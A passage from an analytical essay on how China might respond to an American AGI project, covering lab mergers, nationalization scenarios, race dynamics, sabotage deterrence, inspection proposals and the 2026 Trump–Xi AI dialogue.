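Pooling could also give a Chinese lab nearly as much computing power as an American one. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the United States had about five times as much computing power as China in 2025. If four labs in each country split their national total equally, a merged Chinese lab would have four-fifths as much as any single American lab. The example is simplified, since many chips belong to other companies, but it shows why a merger might tempt a Chinese planner. If Washington merged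 its labs too, the gap would return to five to one.

Sharing chips is not enough to get this benefit. If four labs took turns on a common cluster for three months each, every run would finish sooner, but none would use more computation than a lab could get from its own chips in a year. To make one run larger, the other three labs would have to give up theirs. Beijing would then have one larger attempt instead of four independent ones, and it would have to choose the right lab to run it.

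### What a merger would cost

Recent experience suggests that Beijing would find it hard to choose which lab to back. The ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria said Americans thought they were pulling further ahead of China in the first half of 2026, until Zhipu released GLM 5.2 and then Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Neither company was the obvious national champion. If Beijing had given most of the country's chips to DeepSeek a year earlier because it was the most famous lab, Zhipu and Moonshot might not have been able to train those models.

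Competition also wastes effort, because the labs repeat one another's experiments and bid up salaries for the same researchers. But Beijing may accept some waste, as Zhao Ziyang did in 1986, while nobody knows which approach will work.

The people in a merged lab might not cooperate. Lily Ottinger, another ChinaTalk analyst, has visited several Chinese labs and says that the companies have long rivalries and constantly poach one another's employees. Irene Zhang could not think of a time when China's big technology firms had cooperated. Ottinger thinks the government prefers it when the companies don't get along and don't start big joint projects. A merger could also create the kind of large, politically important company whose power Beijing spent 2020 to 2022 reducing. State ownership would reduce that danger but not remove it, because Beijing would still depend on the few people who understood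 the models.

The risk that researchers would quit or contribute little is part of what The Cairo Review calls a "paradox of control", in which Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can but cannot compel good research. The travel limits weaken this objection somewhat because they now make it harder to leave China, but an engineer could still quit to join a hedge fund in Shanghai.

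A merger would probably also reduce open-weight releases. These have won Chinese labs users abroad, and many Chinese researchers care about them; researchers told Ottinger that openness was in their blood. A single state-run lab with the country's best model would have a strong reason to keep it secret, especially if the model could find weaknesses in foreign networks. Beijing would then lose an advantage that American policy has been giving it. The Cairo Review argued that after the episode over Anthropic's Fable 5, foreign companies had reason to prefer a Chinese model that they could download and that Washington could not switch off. A merged lab could still keep part of this advantage by releasing weaker models openly.

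The last objection is that Beijing can already direct firms it does not own. The Cairo Review's account of state steering adds cybersecurity reviews and model registration to the tools described earlier. The agency that oversees centrally owned state companies has been pressing them to build more computing capacity and support open-source work. China's current five-year plan calls for the government to buy computing services and for national monitoring and dispatch of computing power. If officials can decide which lab gets time on state-built clusters, they can concentrate computing power without moving staff between labs.

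Private companies have also partly tied the labs together. Angela Zhang notes that Alibaba has reportedly invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, partly by giving them cloud credit. According to ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider, Moonshot gets all its computing power from Alibaba. The government could therefore shift chips between several nominally rival labs by instructing one cloud company, although Alibaba trains models too and might prefer to keep the chips.

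This objection is strong against a merger meant for control, because Beijing already has most of the control it needs, but weaker against one meant for computing power, because steering labs doesn't produce chips. Even then, giving one lab priority for new chips would capture a good part of the eleven months with much less harm to competition and morale. If China concentrates its AI effort in the next few years, this kind of favoritism seems considerably more likely than a full merger.

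### When Beijing might take over a lab

The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures, up to nationalization:

1. A lab or model becomes strategically indispensable while the lab resists the state's guidance.
2. A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack or social unrest.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, perhaps over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
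4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold in capability while China still depends on private firms whose incentives conflict with the state's.
5. The state loses control of the computing power itself, for example because leading labs rely on data centers or capital abroad.

The fourth condition is the only one about American AI, and the essay considers it perhaps the most important. It depends on what American labs can do, not who owns them. A private American company could meet it by building a model that threatened China's security, but Washington would not meet it by nationalizing a lab without improving its models. Beijing would also have to believe that its own private firms were not serving the state's interests. If DeepSeek and Moonshot were already doing what officials wanted, American progress would give Beijing little reason to seize them.

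The fifth condition may be the closest to being met. ChinaTalk analysts discuss Chinese labs' use of chips in Malaysia, beyond Beijing's direct reach. Beijing seems to have tolerated this so far, presumably because the labs could not get enough chips at home.

The essay does not cite Chinese planning documents for its list, which is best read as informed judgment. It also predicts that before any formal seizure, Beijing would take steps such as tightening licensing, requiring government access to models, controlling the allocation of computing power and limiting foreign access. The October draft on exports is a modest move in that direction. All five conditions concern taking over a lab rather than merging several, and Beijing could nationalize Moonshot while leaving DeepSeek and Zhipu to compete with it.

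### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

In July 2026, four ChinaTalk writers described three possible outcomes of a Chinese lab building a model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos. Their example was an imaginary Zhipu model called GLM 6.

In the first, Zhipu releases the model openly, as it has released others. Regulators discover too late how dangerous it is, accept the damage, and inspect later models more strictly. In the second, Chinese officials copy Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Ministries and important state companies get the model first and repair their systems, then trusted private firms get it, and eventually the public gets a version with strong safeguards.

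In the third scenario, new rules require labs to report major updates and give the government exclusive access, so officials learn early that Zhipu's GLM 6 is exceptional. They summon Zhipu's leaders and agree that government bodies, including the military, will receive the full model while the public gets a weakened one. The state then persuades other labs to sign over computing power to Zhipu, and the internet regulator recruits some of their best researchers. From outside, Zhipu still looks like an ordinary company. This is much closer to consolidation than Irene Zhang's short version on the podcast, in which other labs simply caught up.

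The writers disagreed about which outcome was most likely:

| Writer | Open release | Staged release | State keeps the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

On the podcast a few days later, Schneider loosely put the three lower estimates of state control at 15 percent each. The table uses the writers' published figures.

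Schneider thought Xi had learned from the technology crackdown that he cannot rely on the state to produce frontier breakthroughs. Ottinger similarly said that private firms had already built excellent models without the state. Zakaria was impressed that Moonshot had released Kimi K3 without visible scrutiny. None of them dismissed state control, and Schneider expected more regulation and minority state investment in any case.

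Irene Zhang's higher estimate comes from China's history of secret projects. Beijing kept its nuclear and satellite programs highly classified, and under Mao it built industrial cities in remote regions to hide them from American and Soviet intelligence. A model is easier to hide than a factory, since satellite photographs don't show which chips a data center contains or what they are used for. Zhang saw personnel as the main difficulty. China has few star AI researchers, and many of them have experience abroad, so the state could not easily staff a secret lab from scratch. She imagined it absorbing part of an existing lab instead.

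Her argument shows that Beijing could hide such a program, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing would want one. It is also hard to test, as she partly acknowledged when she wrote that we would never find out. The lack of a visible takeover would hardly count against her forecast, though it would count against most other forecasts of state control.

All four estimates depend on a Chinese model reaching a dangerous level of ability. An American government project does not trigger state control in any of the scenarios. The United States matters mainly as a source of examples, because Mythos showed what such a model could do and Glasswing showed one way to release it. In the second scenario, American progress loosens state control. Chinese officials hold GLM 6 back for months because nobody wants to take the blame for what it does, then allow its release when they see American models pulling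 further ahead.

On the podcast, Zakaria asked whether China would behave differently if American models were two or three generations beyond Mythos. Ottinger thought a large American lead would make an open release more likely, because Beijing would feel that others had already abandoned restraint and that it should rush to catch up. Irene Zhang agreed, provided that the lead brought the United States real economic or strategic gains.

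The Cairo Review's fourth condition, by contrast, treats an American breakthrough as a reason for Beijing to take control of its labs. Beijing's response to Mythos fits the ChinaTalk view better. American models had crossed an alarming threshold by April 2026, yet Zhipu and Moonshot kept releasing powerful models that summer with no sign of a takeover. But Mythos was a tool for finding flaws in software, and Chinese officials, whose networks foreign hackers had been attacking for years, may have thought they could tolerate it. An American model that seemed able to disable China's nuclear forces would be a much harder test of whether Beijing would leave its labs alone.

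## How the design of an American project could change China's response

Washington would control much of what could alarm Beijing about an American AGI project, including how openly it worked, who ran it, what it was for, and whether China could inspect it or share in the results. The commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI left most of these choices open. Many advocates of a project would say these choices hardly matter, because they expect China to race to build AGI whatever the United States does.

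### If China will race regardless

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this view, model it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. China then does better by racing whether the United States races (2 points instead of 0) or holds back (4 instead of 3). In this model, neither American restraint nor a reassuring project design would change China's choice.

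In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each country likes mutual restraint best, so China should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11 percent) that Washington will too. If the design of an American project raised that chance from 5 to 15 percent, China's best move would change from racing to restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same design wouldn't change China's best move, because racing is better for China however likely Washington is to hold back.

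The dispute over design therefore depends on whether Chinese leaders would rather win alone or have nobody race. They might prefer to win if they thought AGI was decisive and controllable. They would find winning much less attractive if they accepted the warning in *Qiushi* that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Even if China were certain to race, it would still have to choose between one lab and several, which neither game covers.

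### One project and the size of the lead

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, considers whether centralizing AGI development would speed up the race or slow it down. A country with a large lead can slow down later and still stay ahead, so pooling American computing power could reduce racing by widening the lead. But several things could offset this. China might centralize too, and if it did so more efficiently, the American lead would shrink. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause even if the lead gave them time to.

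Forethought tentatively guesses that a single US project would intensify racing, because China would speed up and try harder to steal the models. It considers the overall effect of centralizing very unclear, and its main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power.

If both countries merged their labs, the American lead could shrink, according to the formula for pooling labs in the discussion of Chinese mergers. The United States has four main frontier labs and China at least seven. If each country's labs were equal in size and computing power grew 4.5-fold a year, merging the four American labs would equal 11 months of growth and merging the seven Chinese labs about 15.5 months (ln 7/ln 4.5 = 1.29 years). An eight-month American lead would grow to 19 months after the American merger, then fall to 3.5 after the Chinese one. Actual labs are unequal, so both gains are probably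 too high, but the country that has spread its chips more thinly gains more by pooling them.

The size of the lead Washington sought would also affect which response made sense for China. If Beijing expected to trail by two or three months, it could leave its labs alone. If it expected to trail by about a year, a merger might close most of the gap. No merger would close a gap of four years, so theft, sabotage or negotiation would look better. Consolidation is therefore most tempting when the lead is moderate. Aiming for a very large lead might avert a Chinese merger, but it would also give China the strongest reason to attack. Beijing would also have to estimate the gap, and it might respond to a lead that didn't exist.

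### Secrecy

Keeping the project secret might delay China's response. But if Chinese intelligence discovered it two years in, planners would probably assume that the parts they hadn't found were worse than the parts they had. Washington also could not offer to open the project to inspection while denying that it existed.

Secrecy might also encourage consolidation more directly. If Chinese officials decided they had to hide their own work in return, they would find it easier to hide one or two state-run sites than seven companies that publish papers and release open-weight models.

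The US government could instead announce the project's existence, budget and purpose while keeping its methods and models secret. This would leave Beijing less room to assume the worst, but it would give Chinese officials who wanted their own program a funded American one to cite. Hiding the project entirely seems more likely to backfire if it is long than if it is short, since Beijing would have more time to discover it.

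### Civilian leadership and stated aims

An American AGI project should look less threatening to China if a civilian agency runs it instead of the military, but civilian leadership of the Apollo program did not prevent a race to the moon. The United States gave the landing to NASA, a civilian agency, and worked largely in public. The Soviet Union still responded, although its leaders did not commit to a landing until August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy announced the goal. They also divided their lunar work between rival design bureaus instead of consolidating it. Sergei Korolev's bureau worked on a landing, and Vladimir Chelomei's worked on a flight around the moon.

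Beijing would have good reasons to distrust a claim that the project was civilian. The CIA's first spy satellites flew under the cover of a scientific program called Discoverer. The Department of Energy, an obvious home for an AGI project, is a civilian department that also maintains American nuclear warheads. A general-purpose model would be useful to the military whoever trained it. Civilian leadership would reassure China only if the American military visibly refrained from using the results, and a president seems very unlikely to promise that.

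The project's announced aims would matter in a similar way. If officials described it as "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, in the commission's words, Beijing would conclude that Washington considers AGI decisive and intends to have it first. Officials could instead describe a more modest aim, such as curing diseases or keeping AI under control. Chinese planners would probably find that harder to believe than threatening language, since a government that wanted dominance might say the same thing. Officials also have a domestic reason to use threatening language, because rivalry with China helps persuade Congress to fund the project.

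Plans for using AGI might be more convincing than slogans. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether Washington should centralize AGI development but proposes safeguards in case it does. She wants the project's leaders to plan from the start how they would use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, taking away other countries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She concedes that this may be impossible and, if so, wants them to put diplomacy first.

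Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a geopolitics division to track rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as a threatened attack, the theft of a model or a rival building AGI. Accurate intelligence could prevent needless escalation. If the project's leaders wrongly believed that China was a month behind, they might cut corners and speed up, and Beijing might then merge its labs to keep pace. But an intelligence unit inside the project would have a reason to exaggerate the Chinese threat, because the project's budget would depend on how serious that threat appeared. It would be useful to have analysts elsewhere in government check the unit's assessments.

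### Sabotage instead of a merger

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predicted a different response from China. They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance. A state might begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then bomb data centers if those failed. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and they oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI partly because they think China would try to stop it.

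If China could reliably stall the American project, it would have less need to match it. But Barnett and Scher point out that a standoff based on the threat of interference is stable only if each country can see the other's projects and disrupt them. Security would have to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing models while still letting a rival government observe and disrupt progress. It is hard to see how anyone would deliberately design security that way.

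If a secret, well-defended American project kept Chinese hackers out of its training runs, Beijing would lose its milder options and have to choose between attacking openly, negotiating and building AGI faster itself. Better security could therefore make consolidation more likely, though that would be a poor reason to leave the models easy to steal. Sabotage would only delay the American project, so a cautious Chinese government might threaten sabotage and also speed up its own labs as insurance.

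### Inspection and shared benefits

Washington could offer to let Chinese inspectors confirm that the project was staying within agreed limits. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a centralized project to develop the technology for this, including controls built into AI chips. Inspections would give Beijing information it would otherwise have to guess or steal, and could convince it that the US was keeping to the limits.

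A similar offer failed in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their military sites from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage, and Chinese leaders could suspect the same motive today. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued even the existing talks for the insight they gave into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

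Inspections under an agreement meant to calm the AI race could also encourage China to consolidate its labs, even if the American project alone had not. Beijing would have to guarantee that no Chinese lab was breaking the agreed limits, which would be easier with one frontier lab than with seven.

Sharing the benefits would give China less reason to fear coming second. Aschenbrenner suggested making such an offer once the American lead was secure, when China would have least reason to trust it. An earlier offer would be more believable but harder to get through Congress. When Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the moon in 1963, the Soviet government did not take up the offer, and Congress soon barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with a communist country without congressional consent.

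### When China moves first

An American project might be a response to China. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, China centralizes first. China is short of chips and its leader is worried about a private American lab's progress, so in mid-2026 he orders Chinese companies to share their research. Over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by one company. Most new chips go to a single secure site beside a nuclear power plant. China then steals the American lab's best model, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the lab's security team. In one of the two endings, Washington gives that lab most of its American competitors' computing power.

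In reality, Beijing had not announced any such collective by December 2026, and state-owned investors were buying small stakes in DeepSeek, which still competed with Moonshot and Alibaba. But the scenario's reasons for a merger, scarce chips and fear of a private American lab, are plausible, and neither requires an American government project.

American officials already cite China to justify American policy. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending private companies' lead, but advocates of a government project could use the same argument. The Cairo Review lists a Chinese breakthrough, or evidence that China had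 paired frontier models with its military, among the events that could lead Washington to tighten control.

Either government could alarm the other before completing a project. The Cairo Review's essay warns that each side takes the other's partial controls as proof of militarization. American analysts often treat Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. State investors provided 27 percent of DeepSeek's second funding round, which an official in Washington could mistake for a 27 percent stake in the company. Chinese analysts could similarly overestimate the US government's control over OpenAI because a retired head of the National Security Agency joined its board.

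The leaders of American labs may have made this worse by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The Cairo Review suggests that if Beijing assumes the labs and the government are closely tied, it may take such comparisons as signs of what the state intends. Jensen Huang objected to the comparison while he was running Nvidia, saying that he recommends his chips to his family but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. He had a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but his objection was fair given how the analogy sounds abroad.

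Washington could reduce some of these misunderstandings by stating exactly what each measure allowed it to do. A non-voting government stake, for example, would look less like a takeover if the government published its terms. Such disclosure would not help if Beijing was worried about the classified work, which Washington would be least willing to describe.

### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Chow reported that at the May meeting in Beijing, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* said that technology was discussed lightly and that neither government's summary mentioned it explicitly. But Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

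The US and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with another round due in November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Sputnik. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

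Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had yet explained which incidents the incident channel would cover or what each side would have to disclose. The Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026) wrote in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* that the governments had not settled who would decide whether an incident was a serious threat to national security. The American trade representative had kept chip export controls off the agenda.

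Wang connected the channel to a near miss that CNN had reported just before the September talks. An American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, which led to a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. Neither government has publicly linked this episode to the channel, and Wang's evidence is mainly the timing.

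Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). After the summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), quotes Xi's call for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

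The published accounts of these meetings contain no mention of state control or ownership of the labs, mergers, or an American AGI project. The leaders may have discussed them privately, but both had reasons to avoid these subjects. If Xi complained about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, Trump could ask about state money in DeepSeek.

An incident channel could help the two governments deal with a runaway model or a mistaken intelligence report. Neither government would learn from it whether the other was about to merge its labs. Advance notice of a merger or takeover would do more to prevent misunderstandings about such plans, but the announced agreements do not require it.

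### A body that includes China

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested that the United States use its lead to build an international AI safety body that could include China, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The Cairo Review supports the idea and proposes a narrow agenda that includes testing for dangerous abilities, warning other members before releasing high-risk models, protecting models from theft and reporting incidents. It argues that if Washington excludes China from every serious forum, Beijing will have more reason to treat American safety rules as an attempt to contain China.

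Such a body could make consolidation less likely by giving Chinese leaders some influence over American models before they decided that only a state project would protect China. The IAEA is an awkward model, though. Countries without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the United States and China choose which of their civilian facilities to offer. An AI agency on the same terms would have the least authority over the United States and China, even though its purpose would be to calm the race between them.

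Governments could go further and build AGI together, an idea that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores in a set of papers and unfinished notes. China's response would depend on whether it could join. If the United States built AGI with its allies and left China out, China would have more reason to pool its labs than if the United States had acted alone, because it would face several countries instead of one.

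The two governments also disagree about who should lead AI governance. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said in September that the United Nations should have the central role, Xinhua reported, while Lehane wanted the United States to lead. Trump opposed global regulation altogether at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Cairo Review expected the dialogue to clarify the limits of cooperation more than to produce breakthroughs. It said the best realistic outcome was narrow understandings about incidents and catastrophic risks while the competition to build better models continued.
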